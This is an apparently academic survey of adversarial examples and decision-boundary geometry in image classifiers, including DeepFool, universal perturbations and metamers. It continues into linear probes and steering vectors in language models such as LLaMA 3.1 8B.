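If one class is more common, a trade-off between accuracy on unaltered inputs and accuracy under attack is unavoidable. Suppose a single feature has variance 1 within each class, and 90% of inputs belong to a class with mean 1 and the rest to a class with mean −1. The most accurate threshold for unaltered inputs is −1.10. An attacker who can shift inputs by 0.5 in effect moves the means to 0.5 and −0.5, which moves the best threshold to −2.20.

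| Threshold | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on the rarer class, without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.10 | 93.0% | 87.8% | 46% |
| −2.20 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 12% |

Overall accuracy falls by two percentage points, and the entire loss is in the rarer class. Under attack, the robust classifier is barely more accurate than one that always chooses the common class, which would be right 90% of the time. With three classes, the effect can be more extreme. In an example from Dobriban and colleagues, the classes are centred at −μ, 0 and μ, and 30% of inputs belong to the middle class, yet a classifier that never predicts that class is more robust than the most accurate one.

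Even with equal class sizes, there can be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness if the features have different variances. In the earlier comparison, where the classes were equally common, Fisher's rule was 92% accurate and the centroid rule was 84% accurate. If an attacker can make l2 changes of length 0.1, accuracy falls to 76% for Fisher's rule but only to 82% for the centroid rule.

Dobriban and colleagues find that the best robust linear rule against l-infinity attackers soft-thresholds the class mean, moving each coordinate towards zero by ε and setting it to zero if it would cross. For classes with means μ and −μ and equal variances, a feature whose mean is 0.054 gets no weight against an attacker with ε = 0.108, which agrees with the weak-feature example.

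### Non-robust features

Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues developed this distinction into a general account of adversarial examples. They argue that networks are fragile largely because they rely on patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice. In their account, fragility is a property of the data as much as of the classifier, whereas the off-data account attributes it to weights that have no basis in the data.

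The two accounts differ on whether a perturbation made for one classifier should work on another. Classifiers trained on separate samples of the weak-feature data all put weight on the same weak features, so a perturbation that fools one fools the others. Leftover starting weights are random, so in 2,856 unused dimensions, those of two independently started linear classifiers are almost perpendicular. A change along one classifier's leftover weights affects the other's score only about 2% as much as a change along the other's own.

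Researchers have often observed that adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks, and Tsipras and colleagues suggest that shared non-robust features may be the reason. Transfer is evidence that leftover starting weights don't fully explain adversarial examples. It doesn't rule out every explanation based on how networks behave away from the data, because training on similar data could bend two networks' boundaries in the same way just outside it.

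## Applying the analysis to deep networks

A deep network applies non-linear operations between its layers, so its decision boundary can bend. A direction that matters for one input may therefore have no effect on another. The linear analysis still holds exactly in the network's last layer and, for some networks, within small regions of input space. Elsewhere it is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how far the input is from the boundary and how non-linear the scores are between the two.

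### Where the flat picture is exact

Most classification networks end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the input x into a list of features h, and the last layer gives class k the score w_k·h + b_k. In feature space, the boundaries are flat, the regions are convex, and the decision among K classes depends on at most K − 1 independent directions. ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features and 1,000 class scores, so at least 1,049 independent directions in its feature space have no effect on the decision.

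These facts don't apply to the input. A short step in feature space may require a large change to the image, and some points in feature space correspond to no image.

Many networks are also linear in pieces. Their only non-linear operation is the ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For a network with one hidden layer of m units,

score = v₁ relu(w₁·x + c₁) + … + v_m relu(w_m·x + c_m) + b

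A unit is active if the input to its ReLU is positive. As long as the same units are active, each one contributes v_j(w_j·x + c_j) and the others contribute nothing, so the score is linear in x. The weight vector of this linear function is the sum of v_j w_j over the active units, which is also the gradient of the score. Deeper ReLU networks work the same way, because a chain of linear steps is linear. The inputs that share a set of active units form a convex region of input space with flat sides.

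### A network with four pieces

The network f(x) = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 has two hidden units and four pieces.

| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Score in this piece | Local weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2x₂ − 0.5 | (0, 2) |
| Positive | Negative | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| Negative | Positive | −x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | (−1, 1) |
| Negative | Negative | −0.5 | (0, 0) |

At (1, 0.2), both units are active. The score is −0.1 and the local weights are (0, 2), so the first feature has no effect, and the distance formula gives 0.1/2 = 0.05. This distance is exact because the boundary is closer than the nearest edge of the piece, which is 0.57 away. At (0.2, 0.5), only the first unit is active. The score is 0.2 and the local weights are (1, 1), so both features matter equally and the boundary is 0.2/√2 = 0.14 away. This distance is also exact, since the nearest edge is 0.21 away.

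In a deep network, a direction that doesn't affect the score near an input can affect it farther away. The input (1, 0.3) scores 0.1, and its local weights are also (0, 2). Lowering its first feature from 1 to 0.3 doesn't change the score. At 0.3 the second unit switches off, and lowering the feature further reduces the score, which reaches zero when the feature is 0.2.

The decision boundary consists of two rays that meet at (0.25, 0.25), one running right and the other up and to the left. The negative region is therefore not convex. The inputs (1, 0.2) and (−1, 1.4) both score −0.1, but their midpoint, (0, 0.8), scores 0.3.

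At (−1, 0), no unit is active, so the local weights are zero and the distance formula divides by zero, although the boundary is 1.06 away. Measuring distance in the last layer's feature space doesn't help either. The input's features are (0, 0), and the nearest boundary point in that space is (0.25, −0.25), which no input can produce because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

The pieces also explain why the theorem of Hein and colleagues about confidence far from the data covers these networks. A ReLU network has finitely many convex pieces, and a ray that leaves one can't return to it. Every ray therefore eventually stays in one piece, where the scores change linearly along it. Multiplying (1, 0.2) by α gives a score of 0.4α − 0.5, so the logistic value reaches 0.9994 at α = 20. Multiplying (−1, 0) by α leaves the score at −0.5 however large α is. The theorem excludes this second case,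 in which two classes have identical local weights.

### Estimating the distance to a curved boundary

The boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs where s_i − s_j = 0. At any boundary point where the gradient of this difference is nonzero, it is perpendicular to the boundary. For a linear classifier, this gradient is w_i − w_j everywhere. For a network, the gradient at the image may differ from the gradient at the boundary, so a single step computed with the distance formula may not land on the boundary.

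Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, deal with this by applying the formula repeatedly. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the gap between the winning class's score and each rival's, and the gradient of each gap.
2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient, and pick the rival with the smallest result.
3. Move the input by that distance along the matching gradient, towards the rival.
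4. Repeat from the new position until the decision changes.

The total movement is the estimated smallest change. The steps often converge to a point on the boundary, so in the experiments the total was multiplied by 1.02 to cross it. For other norms, the gradient's dual norm replaces its length, as it did for linear classifiers. With two classes, the procedure is a version of Newton's method for solving equations.

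In the four-piece network, DeepFool reaches the decision boundary but misses the nearest point on it. At (0.1, 0), the score is −0.5 and the local weights are (0, 2), so the first step is 0.25 upwards, to (0.1, 0.25). That point is in another piece, where the score is −0.15 and the weights are (1, 1). The second step leads to (0.175, 0.325), which is on the boundary. The total change has length 0.33, but the nearest boundary point, the corner at (0.25, 0.25), is 0.29 away. The first linear estimate, 0.25, was therefore too short, and the final answer is 14% too long. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss the smallest change. The length of any change that flips the decision is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so DeepFool can overestimate a network's robustness but never underestimate it.

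They measured the average length of the change as a fraction of the image's length, and compared it with the averages for the fast gradient sign method and the slower optimisation that Szegedy and colleagues had used.

| Network | Images | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Slower optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 11% | 39% | 12% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% | 3.9% |
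| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 2.4% |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% | Not computed |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | Not computed |

The slower optimisation took at least 30 times as long and found slightly longer changes. The comparison with the sign method is less fair because that method is designed to keep the l-infinity change small, while the table uses l2 lengths. The experiment also applied one step size, large enough to fool 90% of the images, to the whole dataset.

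The ImageNet figures are close to 1/√d, the typical distance for isotropic data of length one, which is about 0.26% for these images. The match may be a coincidence, since photographs aren't isotropic.

DeepFool measures sensitivity without distinguishing real from mistaken sensitivity. By Melamed and colleagues' result, starting weights left over after training can make a network's gradient point partly in directions in which the data doesn't vary. DeepFool follows the whole gradient, so the change it finds can include movement in those directions.

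### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

The nearest boundary point describes the boundary in only one direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for boundary points in many directions. They first searched for the shortest change to an image that made a network misclassify it while keeping every pixel within its allowed range. They then searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on. Each search minimised a weighted sum of the change's length and the reciprocal of the network's loss.

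Paiton and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. They studied two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, and compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The adversarial training used l2 changes of length 0.5. For ResNet-50, the search found 50 perpendicular directions for every image, and they stopped it there.

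If pixel values had no limits, the same search on a linear classifier with ten classes would end after at most nine directions, because each shortest change lies within the K − 1 = 9 dimensions that affect the decision.

This argument requires each change to be the shortest available. With two classes and w = (1, 1), longer changes along (1, 0) and (0, 1) both reach the boundary and are perpendicular to each other, although only one direction matters. Searches on a deep network are approximate, so the comparison needs some slack. Let D be the distance to the nearest boundary and t_i the distance to a boundary along the i-th direction. For any set of perpendicular directions, a ten-class linear classifier satisfies

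(D/t₁)² + (D/t₂)² + … ≤ 9

because each of the nine rival hyperplanes can contribute at most 1. With 50 directions, the sum must exceed nine if none is more than 2.35 times as long as the shortest. Paiton and colleagues describe the boundary as only marginally farther away in a large subspace than at its closest point. If that holds for all 50 directions, flat boundaries can't explain it, even with an imperfect search.

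The table gives accuracy after changes of a given length along each image's first and tenth directions.

| Length of the change | Ordinary, first direction | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
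| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, shifts each value by little more than one step of the 8-bit scale. For most images, the ordinary network's boundary is that close in at least ten perpendicular directions. The changes needed to reach its boundary became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction, compared with about the twentieth for the adversarially trained network.

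To check what happens between these directions, Paiton and colleagues also searched for the boundary along 100 random directions within each subspace. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as they added dimensions, by less each time. In some images, though, the boundary was much farther away between two of the directions they had found. They excluded boundary points outside the allowed pixel range, leaving at least 40% of the directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Excluding these points probably makes the boundary look closer on average than it is.

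The results are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small isolated pockets. If they did, there would be adversarial examples close to an input in a few directions, but none in the directions between those.

The results are less clear for handwritten digits. Changes of length 2 along the first direction reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 1.8%, but changes of the same length along the tenth left it at 93.6%. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Paiton and colleagues attribute the difficulty to limits on pixel values, since most digit pixels are already nearly black or white. Their overall conclusion that digits and colour images behave alike holds for the effect of adversarial training, but only the colour images have a boundary that is almost as close in the tenth direction as in the first.

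### How much the boundary bends

Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance d. An input that moves at right angles to the shortest path never reaches a flat boundary. If the boundary instead bends round the input like a circle of radius R, the input reaches it after

√(2Rd − d²)

With d = 0.1 and R = 5, a perpendicular direction reaches the boundary after a distance of about 1. With the same d, it reaches the boundary within 0.5 only if R is at most 1.3.

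Curvature is 1/R, and it is positive when the boundary bends around the input and negative when it bends away. In d dimensions, each boundary point has d − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of d − 1 perpendicular directions within the boundary. Computing them requires second derivatives, but a ReLU network's boundary is flat inside each piece and creased between pieces, so Paiton and colleagues retrained their networks with a smooth alternative called the ELU. For each of 50 images, they measured curvature at the boundary points along ten directions.

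Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. Curvature was more extreme within the subspaces the search had found than within random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near the images and halfway between images of different classes. It also moved the boundary farther from the images, so this comparison can't show which change made the network more robust. Training method affected both distance and curvature more than architecture or accuracy did, though the evidence comes from two architectures with one training run for each version.

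The average curvature of the ordinary networks' boundaries tended to be negative, even within the subspaces where the search had found a nearby boundary on all sides. A boundary that wraps evenly around the image would have positive curvature there. The two results may both hold because curvature describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, and the boundary can bend again before it crosses the next search direction. Different directions can also lead to different classes. In either case, the circle gives only a rough sense of scale.

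Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier studies computed curvature wrongly. They tested several formulas on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature is 1/r. Their own formula was accurate to rounding error. One older formula had exactly the error that one extra curvature of zero would cause, which suggests that its other values were correct. Another, from a thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, gave errors in the tens of thousands for a sphere of radius 10 because it used a gradient not scaled to length one. Paiton and colleagues concede that the earlier studies may still have computed the correct values in their own setting.

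### Directions shared across images

An attacker can use the same change on many images to fool a two-class linear classifier. Such changes, called universal perturbations, also exist for deep networks. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) asked what a network's decision boundary must look like for these perturbations to exist.

Their first explanation assumes that the boundary is flat near each image but may have a different normal for each. If all these normals lie in a subspace of m dimensions and every image is at distance 1, then some vector v of length

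√(em)/δ

flips at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images when someone either adds or subtracts it. Here e is 2.718. A ten-class linear classifier has m = 9, so for half the images the bound is 9.9 times the distance to the boundary. Random noise would need a length that grows with √d instead.

In deep networks, the normals typically span more dimensions than there are classes, so the bound is too large to explain why universal perturbations are so short. The second explanation uses curvature. If the boundary curves around most images along the same few directions, a single step along one of those directions moves most of the images across the boundary, even if the step is perpendicular to their normals.

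To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues moved each of 100 CIFAR-10 training images to the decision boundary of LeNet, a small network. They averaged the second derivatives of the score gap at these boundary points and kept the directions with the largest positive average curvature. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length random noise needs to fool most images. A dedicated search algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

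The boundary was almost flat along most other directions, so positive curvature along a few shared directions is compatible with the negative averages Paiton and colleagues found over many directions, though the two studies used very different networks. Computing a true curvature requires dividing by the length of the gradient, which the 2017 calculation doesn't do. This affects the size of each curvature but not its sign, provided the method removed the normal component correctly.

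Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) showed in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that networks use these same directions to classify ordinary images. They found the most curved directions for each class, projected images onto a few of them to remove everything else, and ran the network on the projected images. In many cases, relatively few directions were enough to preserve most of the network's accuracy. Moving images along the flattest directions barely changed any class's score.

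In a two-class linear classifier, if adding a vector raises the score, subtracting it lowers the score by the same amount. Deep networks can behave differently. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network had a direction that looks like mild diamond-shaped stripes. The network classified almost any image as a frog when the stripes were added, and also when they were subtracted.

Jetley and colleagues also found a simpler method that needs no second derivatives. They stacked the DeepFool changes for many images in a matrix and computed the mutually perpendicular directions that account for most of the changes' length. For a linear classifier with ten classes, this matrix would contain at most nine independent directions, ignoring pixel limits. For deep networks, the directions found this way preserved accuracy about as well as those from the curvature method.

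They concluded that a network can't become robust by suppressing these directions without losing accuracy. They illustrated the problem with AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, by shrinking 2,000 photographs from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging them again before classification. Accuracy fell only from 57.8% to 55.8%, while DeepFool changes made for the original network altered 33% of decisions instead of all of them. But making the same changes five times as long, still only 1% of the length of a typical image, raised the figure to 94%. Most of the apparent protection came from using an attack designed for the network without the resizing step.

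The adversarially trained ResNet-50 fits this conclusion, since it was 4.4 points less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one. But these experiments cover only particular trained networks, so they don't prove that every accurate network must use such directions.

### Content that networks ignore

When a network turns 150,528 colour values into 1,000 scores, the scores have at most 1,000 independent gradients at any image, so at least 149,528 independent directions leave every score unchanged to a first approximation. Unlike in a linear classifier, the gradients change with the input, so a path that keeps the scores constant has to keep changing direction.

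Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards to produce the images mentioned earlier, which have different content but identical scores. The network turns an image into an equally long list of numbers. Some of these are the class scores, and the rest aren't used for classification. To apply the swap test to this curved classifier, they combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to get a picture.

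The pictures looked like the image that supplied the unused numbers. The reversible network was about as accurate as common designs of the time, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. An ordinary network can't be run backwards, so for ResNet-152 the researchers used gradient descent to change one image until its scores nearly matched another's. This also worked, so the reversible design didn't cause the result.

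A simpler task shows that high accuracy doesn't prevent the problem. A reversible network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, was 100% accurate, but a point could be moved from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. A second classifier, trained only on the unused numbers, didn't fail on these points, so the network had preserved the relevant information but hadn't used it in the decision.

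Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, which is minus the logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct class. Once a few features predict the class well, using more evidence hardly reduces the loss. They propose training a second classifier to predict the class from the unused numbers, while training the network to make that impossible. Under their assumptions, all the class information then ends up in the scores and stays there when someone alters the images. One assumption is that the alteration doesn't make the unused numbers more informative about the class, but an attacker's alteration need not meet this condition.

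### Metamers

In vision science, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to people. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a reference image in a chosen layer of a network. If the match is exact, every later layer matches too, so matching an early layer is a stricter condition than matching the scores.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main earlier result, from Feather and colleagues (2023). Metamers for the late layers of standard networks were often unrecognisable to people, and other networks usually couldn't classify them either. Each network is therefore insensitive to changes that affect other networks. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were much easier to recognise.

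If the unrecognisable content comes from each network's peculiarities, matching several networks at once should remove it, because the image can then vary only in ways that affect none of them. Lukas and colleagues tested this by starting from a nearly uniform image and adjusting it for one network after another, ten steps at a time. With four convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, even the late-layer metamers were recognisable, meaning that networks gave them the same class as the reference image. With transformers, a newer design, ordinary networks produced metamers that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable, while adversarially trained ones produced natural-looking images that were still hard to recognise. Because recognisability was measured with networks, the results are only indirect evidence about human perception.

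In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) started from an image that strongly activates a network's output for one class, such as "cup". They then searched for images that produce a similar output but differ as much as possible from the first image at a chosen stage of the network. The search needs no gradients, so neuroscientists could also use it on living neurons.

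The changes that ResNet-50 ignored depended on the stage at which the difference was maximised. Maximising it in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, maximising it at a middle layer changed texture, and maximising it at a late layer changed the object's pose. The researchers had 25 people and several other networks classify the resulting images. When the differences were in pixels, images from an adversarially trained network were easier to recognise than those from an ordinary one. This advantage shrank at deeper layers, as the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. Adversarial training with small pixel changes may therefore align a network with human vision mainly at the level of pixels.

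The method creates its pictures with a generator trained on natural images, so it favours natural-looking results and may miss stranger changes that the network also ignores. It also matches the chosen class's output only loosely. In the test on pixels, that output fell by an average of 34%. The search didn't constrain the other classes' outputs, and a decision depends on the gaps between scores, so the network may no longer classify an image as a cup even if its output for "cup" is similar.

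## Choosing a direction in a language model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Meta's open model LLaMA 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 entries, so a token's activations at one layer are a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on such points. To build a probe for toxic language, for example, a researcher runs the model on toxic and harmless texts, stores the activations and fits a logistic regression to tell the two sets apart.

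The probe's boundary is flat in activation space, so the formulas for normals, distances and ignored directions apply to it exactly. But researchers often want the direction more than the classifier. They may use it to read a concept from the activations, to steer the model by shifting its activations to change what it writes, or to remove the concept altogether. A direction that works well for one of these uses can work badly for another.

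### Reading a concept and moving along it

In Haufe's two-channel example, the best filter has weights (1, 2) and the class-mean difference is (3, 0). Suppose the two channels are activations, and someone wants to raise the score of a typical negative input, (−1.5, 0), from −1.5 to 1.5. The shortest shift that does this is (0.6, 1.2), which runs along the weights and has length 1.34. A shift along the class-mean difference has to be (3, 0), with length 3. For any probe, the shift along the class-mean difference is 1/cos θ times as long as the shortest shift, where θ is the tilting angle.

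The short shift ends at (−0.9, 1.2), where x₂ is 3.1 standard deviations from its average. Only about one real input in 500 is that far from the average. The probe's score is now that of a typical positive input even though x₁ has covered only a fifth of the gap between the classes, so the shift is in effect an adversarial perturbation of the probe. The rest of the network doesn't use the probe's weights. If the next layer computes a multiple of x₁, its output also covers only a fifth of the gap.

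The class-mean difference avoids this problem in this example. Both classes have the same Gaussian spread, so adding the difference, (3, 0), to the negative inputs gives them exactly the distribution of the positive ones. Real activations meet these conditions only roughly, and a large enough shift in any direction moves them outside the range of the data.

### How far apart the directions are

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the gap for 150 probes. They let a model write out its reasoning on a question, then copied the activations of one token from that reasoning into a second run, where the prompt asked for the answer alone. They labelled the copied activations "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. The probes predict this label and cover 25 reasoning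 tasks with 9,120 questions, at layers 27, 29 and 31 of LLaMA 3.1 8B and layers 23, 25 and 27 of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Median cosine between | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights and activation pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Activation pattern and class-mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights from different training folds, least similar pair | 0.82 | 0.84 |
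| Class-mean differences from different folds, least similar pair | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The cosines in the first row correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. To change a probe's score by a given amount, a shift along the pattern must therefore be 3.3 or 4.3 times as long as a shift along the weights. The second row is less surprising, because algebra guarantees that the pattern and the class-mean difference are parallel for Fisher's rule, and these regularised logistic probes come close to the same relationship.

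For the last two rows, Mehrafarin and Konstas split each task's questions into five folds and trained the probe five times, leaving out one fold each time. The weights changed noticeably with the choice of questions, while the class-mean difference hardly changed. Any two of the five probes share three quarters of their training questions, so probes trained on entirely separate questions would probably differ more.

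In a study of conflicting instructions, the directions were even farther apart. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models contradictory demands from the developer's system prompt and from the user, such as answering in the JSON data format and answering in plain prose. LLaMA 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, they computed three directions for predicting which side would win, and report the best layer for each:

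- The class-mean difference was 81% accurate, at layer 14.
- Fisher's rule was 97% accurate, at layer 26.
- Logistic regression, trained on 5,000 examples split equally between the two outcomes, was 92% accurate, at layer 20.

Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.07 between the class-mean difference and the logistic direction, 0.02 between the class-mean difference and Fisher's direction, and 0.30 between Fisher's direction and the logistic direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016, so the class-mean difference was only slightly more aligned with Fisher's direction than a random vector would be.

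The three probes have three different boundaries, and their accuracies differ too. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the three directions as distinct normals to the same separating hyperplane, which can't be right because a hyperplane has only one normal, up to length and sign.

Several things could explain why these cosines are lower than those of Mehrafarin and Konstas, though neither study isolates their effects. Balp-Straffon and colleagues pooled 41 kinds of conflict, whose prompts differ in many ways unrelated to which side wins, and a good filter has to cancel all of that variation. For Fisher's rule, they added only a millionth to each variance, which leaves low-variance directions with very large weights. They also trained each logistic probe on 4,000 examples at a time, fewer than the number of activations. A typical LLaMA task in Mehrafarin and Konstas's study had roughly 13,000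 examples, although those from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

For reading alone, the numbers favour a trained probe over the class-mean difference when there is enough data.

### What a high probe accuracy establishes

Perfect accuracy on the training data shows almost nothing when there are more activations than examples, as Cover's theorem implies. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts, such as "horse" and "car", in ResNet50, an image network. They trained each probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. Logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts, but the probes were only 81% accurate on average on new images.

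Accuracy on new data rules out pure memorisation, but the probe may still detect something that merely accompanies the concept. To see how much of the accuracy could come from such correlated features, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected 50 false positives for each trained probe. For a horse probe, these were images without horses that it wrongly classified as containing them. They then trained a second probe to distinguish those images from other images without horses. Although the second probe's training included no images of horses, such probes were 74% accurate at detecting the original concepts. The average cosine between the two probes' weights was 0.62.

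This is good evidence that accuracy isn't enough to establish what a probe detects. The cosine is weaker evidence about what the first probe had learned, because the second probe's training images were selected using the first, which guarantees some overlap. An image misclassified as a horse may also show a cow, and four legs are arguably part of what a horse probe should detect.

A simple remedy is to compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the suspected shortcut. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained such a classifier on the type of conflict, the style of the wording and which instruction came from which side, and it was 80% accurate. The class-mean difference, at 81%, was only 1 point more accurate than this classifier, while Fisher's rule, at 97%, was 17 points more accurate.

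Mehrafarin and Konstas worried that their probes might detect only how far into the reasoning a token came, since early tokens recover the answer more often. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The LLaMA probes at layer 29 averaged 0.84. New probes trained on labels shuffled among tokens at the same position reached only 0.55, so position accounts for little of the result. Probes averaged 0.66 on tasks they weren't trained on, which makes an explanation specific to one task's wording less likely.

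Finding the right concept with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) approximated the computations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, as a network of simpler features. For each prompt, they traced which features raised a probe's score and which raised the probability of the model's next token, and then switched features off.

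| Features switched off | Toxicity score (102.5 before) | Next token changed | Truthfulness score (41.9 before) | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those behind the probe's score only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those behind the next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those behind both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the machinery for representing a concept is separable from that for producing output. The first two rows support this for toxicity, but the method biases the comparison towards that conclusion. The features in the first row were chosen from those that the tracing had not linked to the next token. The test also covers only one token, and a model could use its recognition of an insult several words later. The third row is evidence of overlap, particularly for truthfulness.

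A low accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. A concept may be present in a form that no flat boundary can separate.

### When steering works

The standard way to steer a model is to add the class-mean difference to its activations while it generates text. To compute this difference, a researcher runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the answer shows the desired behaviour, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's in each pair, and averages the results.

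Steering works much better for some behaviours than for others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered the 2023 model Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13 on 36 behaviours from a set of questions about an assistant's conduct and personality. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other prompts. Steering worked best when a behaviour's 250 individual differences pointed in similar directions. For the six least steerable behaviours, the differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to their own average.

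An average exists whether or not the differences agree. If n differences of equal length have an average cosine of c with one another, their average cosine with the mean is

√(c + (1 − c)/n)

With 250 differences, this is about 0.06 if they are unrelated (c = 0) and 0.50 if c is 0.25. Braun found that, for most behaviours, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with one computed from 500, but this stability is weak evidence that the individual differences agree. Even if c is only 0.1, a vector from 150 of the 500 pairs has a cosine of about 0.98 with the full vector, while a typical individual difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with it. Checking the agreement requires only the differences already computed.

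*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of writing the prompts. All seven produced the desired effect on average, but steering often had the opposite effect on individual samples. No way of writing the prompts was clearly best. The seven vectors for one behaviour often pointed in different directions, so a behaviour may not have a single steering direction.

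Braun also found that steering worked better when a behaviour's two classes were well separated along the class-mean difference. Results from Balp-Straffon and colleagues seem to show the opposite. They steered LLaMA 3.1 8B at layer 12 towards obeying the system prompt on four of their conflicts, and generated 768 answers per setting. The table shows the share of answers that followed the system prompt, excluding those that broke down into repetition or had other faults.

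| Direction added | Length of the shift | Followed the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13% |
| Logistic direction of a single conflict | 5 | 11–26% |
| Average of the four logistic directions | 5 | 40% |
| Average of the four logistic directions | 7 | 53% |

Fisher's direction separated the outcomes best at this layer, but steering along it reached only 16% and caused refusals and repetition. The two-channel example would suggest this result, although the experiment doesn't show whether the activations had left their normal range.

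Braun always steered with the class-mean difference and compared behaviours, so good separation identified the behaviours that this direction steers well. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared different directions for the same behaviours, and the direction with the best separation achieved it partly by cancelling noise. A researcher can therefore sensibly use separation to decide whether to steer a behaviour, but not to choose the steering direction.

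It is harder to explain why the average worked. Each conflict's probe presumably has weights that cancel noise specific to that conflict's prompts, and averaging four probes shrinks whatever they don't share. But a logistic probe trained on all the conflicts together steered less well, even though its direction was close to the average. Steering with the average also had no effect on two of the eight combinations of conflict and side. Balp-Straffon and colleagues didn't steer with the class-mean difference, so their study can't show whether a combination of filters steers better than it does.

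Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each question its own direction. They took the average of the question's recovering activations, subtracted half the average of its failed ones, and rotated the activations at the end of the prompt to point in that direction before the model answered. On prompts that asked for the answer alone, accuracy rose from 46% to 85% on LLaMA and from 52% to 86% on Qwen, above the 69% and 77% that the models reached when told to reason step by step. The models still wrote short intermediate steps where the answer had to be computed, but they used about 19 tokens per question on average, roughly a tenth of what full reasoning took. When the researchers averaged these directions over all the questions in a task, the gain vanished, with accuracy at 46% and 50%.

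The experiment shows that a helpful direction exists for most questions, but not that anyone could find it for a new one, because sorting activations into recovering and failed requires the correct answer. It also shows that reading activations and steering them are only loosely connected. On a task about judging causes, the Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, yet the question-specific directions raised accuracy to 86%.

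### From filter to pattern on Waterbirds

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested a few separate directions. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested a continuous range, but in an image model, DINOv2. They had a slightly different aim, which was to train a classifier that uses one concept and ignores another.

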